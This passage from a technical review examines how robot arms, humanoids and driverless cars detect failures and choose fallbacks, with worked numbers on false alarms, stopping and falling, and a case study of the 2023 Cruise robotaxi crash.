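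This approach also needs only successful runs. The team tested it on four simulated tasks, including placing a square on a peg and passing a hammer from one arm to another, and on two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill with a pair of Franka arms. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing would score 50%. The average was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms, but these figures use whichever measure did best in each test, and an engineer who had to choose one in advance would probably get a lower score.

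A policy can succeed even in an unusual scene. In the Close Box test, Agia and colleagues also tried detectors that compared images with those from successful runs. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, these detectors flagged every run, although the policy succeeded in 41% of them. The consistency check raised false alarms in only 7% of those successes.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) instead detects failures from the internal numbers that a policy, in this case a vision-language-action model, computes before it produces an action. In failing runs, even of different tasks, these numbers tended to fall in the same region. The researchers trained a small network to convert them into a failure score. Training requires both failed and successful runs, but a person has to label only each run's outcome, not the moment it went wrong.

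They tested the detector with three policies in simulation and one on a real Franka arm. The real-arm data comprised 780 runs, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. Averaged over the simulated tests, the two versions of SAFE had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks seen in training and 0.78 and 0.77 on held-out tasks. With OpenVLA, SAFE's AUROC on held-out tasks was about 0.73, compared with 0.50 to 0.54 for measures based on the probabilities of OpenVLA's chosen actions. This agrees with Godwin's finding that OpenVLA's confidence was no better than guessing, and shows that the network contains information about failure that its output probabilities do not reflect.

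SAFE also runs much faster than Sentinel's consistency check, adding less than a millisecond to each step. The consistency check draws 256 plans at each step, which Xu and colleagues found took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own best measure.

### Detectors in a changed room

On the real arms, Xu and colleagues changed the conditions by crumpling the towel and putting a spatula beside it, or by using a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. With thresholds calibrated under normal conditions, most detectors became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a home robot cannot collect such runs every time conditions change. The team points out that many of the successful runs under the new conditions were slow or jerky and might reasonably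 count as failures. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked well after the researchers moved a camera by 10 centimetres during the run.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare a detector for such changes. They started from SAFE, ran the policy again with extra objects on the table, different backgrounds and reworded instructions, and used these runs for training and calibration. They tested the detector in simulation and on a real Franka arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks.

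The improvement was consistent, but the real-world results were modest. With a policy called π0, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST scored 0.54 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real. A detector that flagged every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With another policy, π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81 and flagging everything scored 0.77. The SAFE and SAFECAST scores are averages over many thresholds, including poor ones, so a well-chosen threshold could do better. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee of conformal prediction and may still fail on changes they did not include.

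### When most alarms are false

These tests often include many failures so that researchers can measure detection precisely. A robot at work should fail much less often, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false. Masti (2026) cites a survey of 205 underwater missions, of which 11 (about 5%) ended early because of faulty actuators.

Suppose a robot arm makes 1,000 attempts and 50 of them (5%) fail. A detector that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful attempts would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms would be correct. If half of the attempts failed, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

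In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) tested a detector under almost exactly these conditions. Like SAFE, it uses the policy's internal numbers. They applied it to 2,772 simulated runs, of which 135 (4.9%) had failed. The table compares two of their thresholds with the example.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
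| Example above, 1,000 attempts | 45 of 50 | 95 | 32% |
| Threshold 0.99, 2,772 runs | 108 of 135 | about 53 | 67% |
| Threshold 0.90, 2,772 runs | about 130 of 135 | about 161 | 45% |

Lowering the threshold catches about 22 more failures but adds about 108 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the robot does after an alarm. The extra alarms do little harm if the robot only pauses for a second. If it calls a person, most of the extra calls waste that person's time, and the person may start to ignore alarms.

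### How much warning an alarm gives

As on Hannibal, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays alarms for real faults. Suppose a score is 0.20 when the arm makes a mistake and then rises by 0.05 per second. It reaches the threshold of 0.38 after 3.6 seconds and the stricter threshold of 0.55 after 7 seconds.

Published detection times usually do not show this delay. On the real robot, Sentinel's alarms came an average of 9.6 seconds after the start of the failed runs, but this is not the time since the mistake. GPT-4o alone took an average of 14 seconds to answer a query in 2024. An arm moving at 20 centimetres a second can travel 2.8 metres in that time, so the video check suits failures such as stalling, which do no immediate harm.

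Gu and colleagues asked people to mark the moment when each failed run went wrong, and found that SAFE sometimes raised the alarm before that moment. *FailureSpot* (2026) focuses on timing. Its researchers checked each run frame by frame and marked the first clear deviation, such as missing the object or getting stuck. They then judged the detector on whether its output was right at each step, a stricter test than whether it was right about the whole run. A detector tested only on whole runs could get full credit for an alarm that came after a cup had hit the floor.

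### What the robot does after an alarm

The simplest response is to pause. This is usually harmless for an arm above a table, but it does not finish the task. The robot can also retry, switch to a simpler skill or call for help.

Landeg and Tambe measured the whole process from alarm to outcome. When the predicted probability of failure exceeds a threshold, their software pauses the policy and moves the arm back along its recent path. If the arm passes the point where the gripper closed, the software reopens the gripper. It then returns control to the same policy, which tries again from the earlier position. The software records the arm's actual movements rather than the policy's commands, because an arm that had pressed against a table would otherwise reverse a movement it never made.

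They tested three policies on a set of long simulated tasks, with 2,500 runs for each policy with the detector and 2,500 without.

| Policy | Success without the detector | Success with detection and retry | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

Part of the gain for π0.5 may come from how the researchers chose the settings. The gain was 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6 on runs they had not used to choose the settings. For the other two policies, the gains on such runs were about the same as in the table.

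A retry can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. In the earlier example, suppose retries rescue 18 (40%) of the 45 failures that the detector catches. If they spoil 5% of the 95 runs with false alarms, the robot loses about 5 successes, which still leaves a net gain. If they spoil 20%, the robot loses 19 and would do better without the detector. The danger grows as the policy improves. On one set of short tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 99.2% of runs, and Landeg and Tambe calculate that spoiling 1% of those successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. On the long tasks, one combination of a low threshold and long retreats reduced this policy's success rate by 1.9 percentage points.

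False alarms did little harm with π0-FAST. The detector raised at least one alarm in about 34% of runs, although the policy alone failed in only 15%. More than half of the runs with an alarm would therefore probably have succeeded anyway, but the overall success rate still rose by 7 percentage points. Moving the arm back a short way rarely ruined a good run, so the designers could use a sensitive detector. The same detector would have been a nuisance if its alarms had gone to human operators.

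All these results come from simulation, and retracing the arm's path does not put a fallen object back. The retry also uses the same policy, which may repeat its mistake. *FAR* (2026) addresses this by changing the robot's behaviour after a failure and exploring small variations. It covers three real tasks and nine simulated ones. *VLCP* (2026) rewrites the robot's control program after a failed step. It recovered from 27.3% of failures in 75 simulated pick-and-place runs, while a version that observed the scene only at the start recovered from none.

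A separate recovery skill can also undo changes to the scene. In *Recova* (2026), these skills raised average success from 77.5% to 87.5%. The largest gains, 15 points each, came from stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced object can block every later step. The project also used human help to improve the policy. On one task, people took over in seven of eight runs in the first round of data collection. In the fourth round, after the researchers had retrained the policy on the earlier rounds, people took over in none of seven. These are too few runs to give a reliable rate, but they show how calls for help can become less frequent.

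### Whether the detector misses what the policy misses

If a policy and its detector learn from the same data, they may fail in the same situations, as redundant computers do in a common-cause failure. Suppose an arm makes 900 attempts in good light, where it fails 5% of the time, and 100 in glare, where it fails 40% of the time. That is 45 failures in good light and 40 in glare. If the detector catches 90% of the failures in good light but only 30% of those in glare, it catches about 52 of 85, or 62%. Testing only in good light would have given an estimate of 90%.

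The concern is strongest for detectors that use the policy's internal numbers. If the policy's vision layers do not register a transparent glass, no detector can recover it from those numbers. Consistent with this concern, SAFE was less accurate on new tasks than on familiar ones for several policies, and it did poorly in the altered rooms used by Rajaprakash and colleagues. Measures based on unusual inputs can also miss things. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

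There is also good evidence that the blind spots differ. SAFE could detect failures on new tasks when OpenVLA's output probabilities could not, probably because SAFE's training labels marked which runs had failed. In Landeg and Tambe's tests, only 29 failures in 30,000 runs happened without any alarm. But the detector had trained on the same simulated tasks, and sensitive thresholds made frequent alarms likely, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would work in a new kitchen.

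Sentinel provides the clearest evidence for using a second source of information. Its consistency check uses only the policy's plans, and it missed more than half of the failures in which those plans were steady but wrong. The vision-language model, which was trained on different data and given a description of the task, caught most of the failures that the consistency check missed. The two detectors are not fully independent, because both depend on the robot's cameras.

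Some failures can be detected without a learned model. Liu and colleagues describe a policy that failed to grasp a bowl and then moved its empty gripper along the usual route to the plate. A sensor that measures the gap between the gripper's fingers could detect this, and a written rule much like those on Hannibal could stop the arm before it moves to the plate if the fingers have closed completely. The rule would work on a new task or in glare because it uses neither the camera nor the training data, but it would not detect that the gripper had picked up the wrong bowl.

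## Humanoid robots: stopping a machine that falls when power is cut

A humanoid robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so an ordinary emergency stop can make it fall. A robot arm bolted to a table can pause after an alarm without falling because its base holds it up.

### Three ways to stop an arm

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, part of a manual for industrial arms, summarises them. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on.

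An arm ends up standing still after either a category 0 or a category 1 stop, so the choice mainly affects the path it follows while stopping. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. The arm stops this way when it exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of its control system has a fault. In a category 1 stop, it stays on its path.

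All three categories are harder to use on two legs:

- Category 0: without power, the legs give way. Brakes that locked every joint would not solve this, because a rigid robot in mid-step still topples. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways of falling for the Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid. Going limp produced the highest accelerations and joint forces.
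- Category 1: the robot must first reach a pose that it can hold without power, such as sitting or lying down. If it is still standing when the power goes off, the controlled stop has only delayed the fall.
- Category 2: the robot can stand still, but only while its balance sensors, computer and motors all keep working. A fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop.

### The draft standard for robots that balance

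Existing standards did not cover such machines in factories. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks (ISO 3691-4) excludes them, the one for industrial robots (ISO 10218) does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025 and had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. It applies to workplaces that restrict public access. The draft sets safety requirements for all significant hazards in normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A second part will cover integrating these robots into particular applications. ISO's public summary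 gives no stopping times, force limits or list of acceptable fallbacks, and the draft may still change.

European manufacturers may need a safe way to stop humanoids before the standard is finished. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. But the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a review of five planned ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots found that none had been published. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months.

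### Standing, sitting, stepping or falling

Standing still is the quickest of a humanoid's main fallbacks if the robot is already steady. Crouching or sitting takes longer but reduces the energy of a later fall. A 35-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor has about 240 joules of potential energy, and lowering the centre of mass to 0.35 metres halves that.

A robot that is already tipping may have to take a step. A common estimate of where the foot must land is the capture point, which lies ahead of the centre of mass by

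*x* = *v*√(*h*/*g*),

where *v* is the speed of the centre of mass, *h* its height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With *h* = 0.7 metres, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second must step about 13 centimetres ahead. At 2 metres per second it must step 53 centimetres ahead, which may be farther than a small robot can reach in time. If no step can save it, the last option is a controlled fall.

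Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied when the first of these fallbacks works. Their Unitree G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it. The fallback controller was meant to leave the robot standing upright with both feet on the ground and its arms in a fixed position. The team recorded the robot's states during the task, loaded them into a simulator and triggered the fallback from each one.

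The stop failed from about a third of the states sampled from the real robot. In the simulated version of the task, the robot usually failed by hitting something with its upper body while its legs stayed still, rather than by falling. The fallback controller had no information about the robot's surroundings, so a stop that is safe in an empty room can cause a collision when the robot is reaching into a cart.

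Sun and colleagues then trained a network to predict whether a stop would succeed. On five new recordings from the real robot, it correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, the share of unsafe states it identified fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when floor friction was raised beyond the training range, because the robot tipped over the edges of its feet when it stopped sharply.

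By accepting more false alarms, the team raised recognition of unsafe states above 99% in simulation, and they argue that this satisfies SIL 2, an industrial safety level. This is too generous, because 99% is the SIL 2 minimum only for protections that have to act no more than about once a year. Those that have to act more often must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the monitor met one unsafe state an hour and missed 0.6% of them, it would miss one about every 160 hours. SIL 2 also covers hardware faults and how engineers develop the system, which a classifier test cannot assess.

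### Learning to fall

People protect their heads when they fall and can let an arm take the damage. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a robot's rigid metal parts don't absorb impact well or heal, and that one broken wrist or knee can put the whole robot out of service. Copying the way people fall may therefore not be the best strategy.

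*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a network that predicts unavoidable falls with a learned policy that takes over when one begins. Training penalised impacts on the head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as those on the shins and shoulders. The policy learned to lower the pelvis, brace with the elbows and flip the hands away from the ground. It also sometimes turned the waist by 180 degrees, which no person could do.

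In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the learned policy had an average peak contact force of 1,279 newtons, 68% lower than the 4,036 newtons for a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. A fairer comparison is with damping, in which the joints resist motion without aiming for any position, so the robot sinks. Damping averaged 3,138 newtons, and the policy's force was still 59% lower. The head or hands hit something in 56% of falls with damping and 0.7% with the policy.

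The measured gain on a real Unitree G1 was smaller. The peak impulse over a tenth of a second, which combines the force of the impact with its duration, was 286.1 newton-seconds with the policy and 367.1 with damping, a reduction of 22%. This agrees fairly well with the 18% reduction in a similar measure in simulation, but the larger reductions in force and joint torque were measured only in simulation. The policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

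The fall predictor warned of falls 0.41 seconds ahead on average and misclassified 0.06% of stable states. At 50 checks a second, that would cause a false alarm every 33 seconds if the errors were evenly spread, and each one would make a stable robot throw itself to the ground. False alarms should be rarer in ordinary walking, because the team measured the error rate on a simulated robot that it had deliberately disturbed. Its push tests on the real robot produced no false alarms.

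A robot should therefore fall only when no milder fallback will work. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives humanoids doing flips two learned backups, one for abandoning the flip and landing on their feet and another for falling while protecting the head and hands. At every step, one network predicts whether the robot can continue the flip without falling, and another predicts whether it can land without falling. The robot continues if the first prediction is yes, lands if only the second is, and falls protectively if neither is. The table gives results for a simulated G1 under strong disturbances.

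| Backups available | Flip completed | Robot fell | Head hit the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Landing only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Both | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

The version with both backups protected the head best, but it fell more than three times as often as the version that always tried to land. Ju and colleagues wanted to protect expensive hardware, but an operator concerned about someone standing nearby might prefer the version that falls least often.

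The team also tested the backups on a real humanoid, the LimX Oli, during side flips. When a person triggered them, the robot landed on its feet in 17 of 19 trials and protected its head and hands in 12 of 16. When the full system selected the behaviour, it achieved its aim in 15 of 18 trials. That is encouraging for such a violent movement, but with only 18 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 96%.

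*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) applies a similar choice to emergency stops. Learned estimators predict whether a stop policy can safely halt the robot from its current state. If they predict that the policy cannot, the robot switches to damping.

### What protects people from a learned fall

Training penalised these fall policies for damage to the robot but not for harm to people. A policy that has learned to throw out an arm to protect the head gets the same score whether the arm lands on the floor or on a child. Meng and colleagues' policy uses only joint and orientation sensors, so it could not avoid the child even if its training had penalised such contact. *VIGOR* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many fall policies train without vision, often on flat ground, and proposes a method that uses vision. Cameras may not help much during a fall, though,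 because the view changes rapidly and the robot has less than half a second to act.

Protection for people therefore has to work even when the fall policy does not. Fences and sensors that detect an approaching person can keep people out of reach. For ordinary arms, ABB's *Safety manual for robot* likewise describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards. Padding also works without any software. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combined soft protectors with a policy that learned to land on them, and the robot fell repeatedly without structural damage. This shows that the padding protects the robot, but not how badly the robot would hurt a person underneath.

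A learned fall policy also needs a working computer and power. If either fails, simple circuits in the motor drives could still damp the joints by connecting each motor's terminals together, which makes many electric motors resist turning. The robot would fall with less control than under the policy, but more slowly than if its joints went limp.

### A permission that runs out

A robot also needs a rule for starting its fallback when the software in charge of the task stops working properly. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes one based on a lease, a permission with a time limit. The robot's onboard motion controller accepts commands for a task only until a deadline on its own clock. A supervisor can renew the lease only after completing a full check of the task with valid evidence. If no renewal arrives, the controller starts a fallback that engineers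 set in advance.

A new output from the learned policy cannot renew the lease, because a policy that kept sending well-formed but useless commands, like OpenVLA with its empty gripper, would then stay in control indefinitely. A heartbeat from the supervisor's computer is not enough either, because the part of a program that checks the task can freeze while another part keeps sending heartbeats.

Each command also has its own expiry time, based partly on the age of the camera image or other observation used to produce it. The local controller carries out a command only while both the command and the lease are valid. It rejects late renewals, so a message delayed in the network cannot restore an expired lease.

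Suppose a humanoid walks at 0.5 metres per second with a lease of 300 milliseconds. Its supervisor normally renews the lease every 100 milliseconds, and switching to the fallback takes 20 milliseconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The supervisor completes a check and renews the lease until 300 ms |
| 40 ms | The supervisor freezes |
| 100 ms and 200 ms | The policy sends new commands, and the robot carries them out, but the lease still ends at 300 ms |
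| 280 ms | The local controller begins switching to the fallback |
| 300 ms | The fallback takes over and starts slowing the robot |
| 1,200 ms | The robot stands still |

The robot travels 15 centimetres before the fallback takes over and about 22 more while slowing down steadily, for a total of about 37, so it would stop before hitting a shelf half a metre away. With a lease of one second, it would travel about 72 centimetres and hit the shelf. But a very short lease would sometimes stop a healthy robot. If renewals can arrive 40 milliseconds late, the gap between two of them can reach 140 milliseconds, which is too long for a lease of 120 milliseconds.

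The lease limits how long a robot can act without supervision, but a supervisor whose check misses a person in the robot's path will still renew the lease on time. The local controller must also keep working through the fault, which it may not do if it shares a computer with the supervisor.

### A hot pan and a person's weight

The local controller starts a fallback when the lease expires, but the right fallback depends on what the robot is doing. If a kitchen robot loses its main camera while its hands are empty, it can stand still and then sit down. If it is carrying a pan of hot oil, sitting quickly might spill the oil and opening the gripper would, so it should slow down gently, keep the pan level and maintain its grip.

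A robot helping someone out of a chair could drop the person by letting go or trap them by stiffening every joint. It may need to keep supporting their weight and lower them slowly back into the chair. It would need this same fallback after a camera fault, a lost network connection or a frozen supervisor. A single fault can also require several fallbacks.

Holding on also works only temporarily. *Physical AI* notes that a loaded gripper may have to maintain a limited force, but that heat and energy limit how long it can. The robot therefore needs a second step, such as putting the pan on a nearby surface or calling a person to take it.

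The local controller must have information about the load before a fault occurs. If only the camera software records that the gripper is holding hot oil, that information may be lost when the camera fails. The supervisor could send a description of the current load and a suitable fallback with each lease renewal. The local controller would then have a recent instruction when renewals stopped, although it could be out of date if the person had just begun to stand.

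The draft of ISO 25785-1 covers only industrial environments, so it does not apply to either example if it happens in a home. The draft also excludes loads that can be inherently dangerous to handle, such as molten metal or acids.

### Does balance have to be fail-operational?

A humanoid standing near people cannot reach a harmless state without its balance controller. This is the main argument for making that controller fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working when any single sensor, computer or power supply fails. This requires spares of these parts and a backup controller that does not share the primary controller's faults, such as a simple hand-written program for standing and sitting. Spare motors would add a lot of weight, but a controller can sometimes compensate for a weak joint, as the trained walking robots did.

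As with Ingenuity, the need is temporary. A robot that can sit down in two seconds needs reserve power and working balance only for that long, provided it has somewhere to sit and is not supporting a person.

Designers can instead reduce the harm a fall would do, for example by keeping people at a distance. A robot 1.7 metres tall might reach 2.2 metres from its feet as it falls with an arm outstretched. If the fall takes a second, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.6 metres. The robot would therefore need a clear radius of 3.8 metres, or about 45 square metres of floor. This is practical in a fenced part of a warehouse, but a robot meant to work beside people can't keep them that far away.

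A lighter body also makes a fall less dangerous. Meng and colleagues give the weight of full-scale humanoids as 30 to 80 kilograms. A 30-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.7 metres has about 206 joules of potential energy to lose in a fall, compared with about 706 for an 80-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres. The lighter robot can still injure someone, especially if a hard edge hits their head, but a light, padded, slow-moving robot may not need a fully duplicated balance system for simple jobs.

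Neither alternative is enough for a robot that supports a person, because it has to stay close to them and be strong and heavy enough to carry part of their weight. The robot needs either a balance controller that keeps working after a fault or a body that stays upright without one, such as one with a wide wheeled base.

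## The Cruise crash of October 2023: a fallback chosen on a wrong diagnosis

A car can stop without falling over, so its fallbacks are easier to carry out than a humanoid's. But its software still has to choose between them based on a diagnosis of what has just happened. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath because its software had misjudged where she was. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

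The fullest account is a filing by Cruise (2024) to a California regulator. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent, with many passages blacked out. Cruise paid for both. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the two documents' timelines and recommends assuming that both documents present the company as favourably as possible.

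### From the first impact to the final stop

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across the intersection towards a crosswalk on the far side. A pedestrian then entered the crosswalk against her signal. The times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
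| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
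| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 20 feet farther on | 0 mph |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had braked when she landed in its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. It started braking about half a second later. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left about 2.1 seconds to start braking.

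Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software's collision detection subsystem both detected collisions and selected the response. The car pulled over in many cases and stayed where it was in others, depending on what it had hit, which side of the car had made contact, and how severe the collision seemed.

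The subsystem inferred the point of impact from tracking data recorded just before contact. According to Exponent, the pedestrian was by then largely hidden from the relevant lidar sensors, with only one raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the subsystem recorded a side impact. That led to a milder response called an outermost lane stop, in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road, instead of an emergency stop.

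A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, and the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the wrong diagnosis.

The software had also stopped reliably classifying the pedestrian as a person, but this did not affect the response. The subsystem treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person, so an uncertain classification still led to caution. Exponent describes no similar default for an uncertain point of impact. Its published text lists only front, rear, left and right.

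Other evidence could have corrected the mistake. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Koopman adds that the car had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away seconds earlier. Her disappearance from the tracking data should have been a reason to stay put.

A different diagnostic system ended the dragging. Cruise ranked malfunctions of the car in five levels, each with its own fallback:

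| Level | Condition of the car | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Finish the day's work |
| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip if possible, under stricter limits, and return for repair |
| 3 | Reduced driving performance | Pull over at a safe place |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually while steering out of high-risk areas |
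| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the other wheels'. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the fallback was gradual, which fits the three seconds it took. Without the stop, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. This diagnosis was also wrong, since the wheels were working, but the fallback it triggered happened to help.

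### Which parts were learned

The published text identifies one learned component, the program that predicted the movements of other road users. Exponent describes it as an "end-to-end deep learning-based prediction model". It correctly predicted that the pedestrian would clear the robotaxi's lane, and the car sped up by 8 mph while she was still crossing that lane. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's traffic rules, which require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

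About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, her predicted path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's route. It did not account for what would happen if the Nissan and the pedestrian collided.

Exponent describes the collision response in terms of thresholds, categories and prescribed manoeuvres, which are typical of written rules. It does not say whether a trained model produced any of the estimates behind them. Cruise blacked out the tables used to choose the response, and most of the description of perception is also missing, so the public documents do not establish whether a learned component lost track of the pedestrian.

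Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It used "fault" more narrowly than Avižienis and colleagues do. In their terms, a design that relies on tracking data where the sensors have a blind spot is itself a fault, the wrong position was the error, and the dragging was the failure. Nothing between the tracker and the choice of fallback stopped the error from spreading.

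### Why pulling over is often right

A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard because another vehicle may hit it and it may block an ambulance. Smart Cities Dive reports complaints about stranded Cruise vehicles almost from the start of the San Francisco service in summer 2022, along with accusations that they interfered with emergency vehicles. Koopman (2024) suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that this criticism may have led Cruise to program an immediate pull-over, although the investigators did not give this reason.

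Pulling over to the kerb is usually sensible after a minor collision between two cars if everybody is accounted for, but an emergency stop is sensible if somebody may be under the car. Cruise could have tested both manoeuvres thoroughly without discovering the danger, which came from pulling over when the situation called for an emergency stop. A system that assigns a fallback to each fault can therefore still act dangerously if it misdiagnoses the fault.

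The term "minimal risk condition" can obscure this. Koopman notes that the definition requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. The definition also describes the car's final state, but the harm in San Francisco happened while the car was still trying to reach that state.

### A choice between staying and pulling over

Suppose a serious injury counts as 100 units of harm. If the car stays in its lane for 20 minutes until help arrives, there is a 0.5% chance that another vehicle hits it and seriously injures somebody, so staying has an expected harm of 0.5. Pulling over does no harm if nobody is underneath and causes 100 units of extra harm if somebody is. If *p* is the probability that somebody is underneath, staying is better when

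100*p* > 0.5, or *p* > 0.5%.

The car should therefore stay even when it is 99% certain that nobody is there.

A fairly accurate diagnosis may not be enough to justify moving. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 collisions with something other than a vehicle, 100 leave a person under the car. The software wrongly reports a side impact in 5 of those 100, and correctly reports one in 720 of the other 900. Only 5 of the 725 side-impact reports, or about 0.7%, are wrong, and the software has recognised 95% of the dangerous cases. Pulling over after every reported side impact still does more expected harm than staying put.

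The car can also wait 30 seconds while a remote worker looks through its cameras, then pull over if the worker sees nobody. The table assumes the worker misses one trapped person in ten and the risk from traffic grows steadily with time in the lane.

| Chance that somebody is underneath | Pull over at once | Stay for 20 minutes | Wait for a remote check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.014 |
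| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.023 |
| 0.7% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.086 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.5 | 1.06 |

Pulling over immediately is best only when the chance that someone is under the car is tiny. Over a wide middle range, a short wait for a remote check is much better than either pulling over at once or staying put until somebody on the scene has looked underneath. At 10%, the remote check is not reliable enough, and the car should stay until that person has looked. All these thresholds would be higher on a motorway, where a stopped car is in much more danger.

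The robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, so a short wait for them would probably have been enough in this case. Koopman recommends such a wait after a collision, and argues that a car should not move until its software has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. Waiting only helps if the connection works and someone is available, which may not be the case when many of a company's vehicles need help at once.

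### What the recall fixed

According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they could improve detection of pedestrians close to or under a car. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October.

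A week later Cruise recalled the collision detection subsystem in all 950 units of its driverless software. It stated that, with an update to the subsystem, the robotaxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report does not explain how the updated subsystem determines whether the car should stay stationary. It describes a defect that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, so the update should at least handle crashes very similar to this one.

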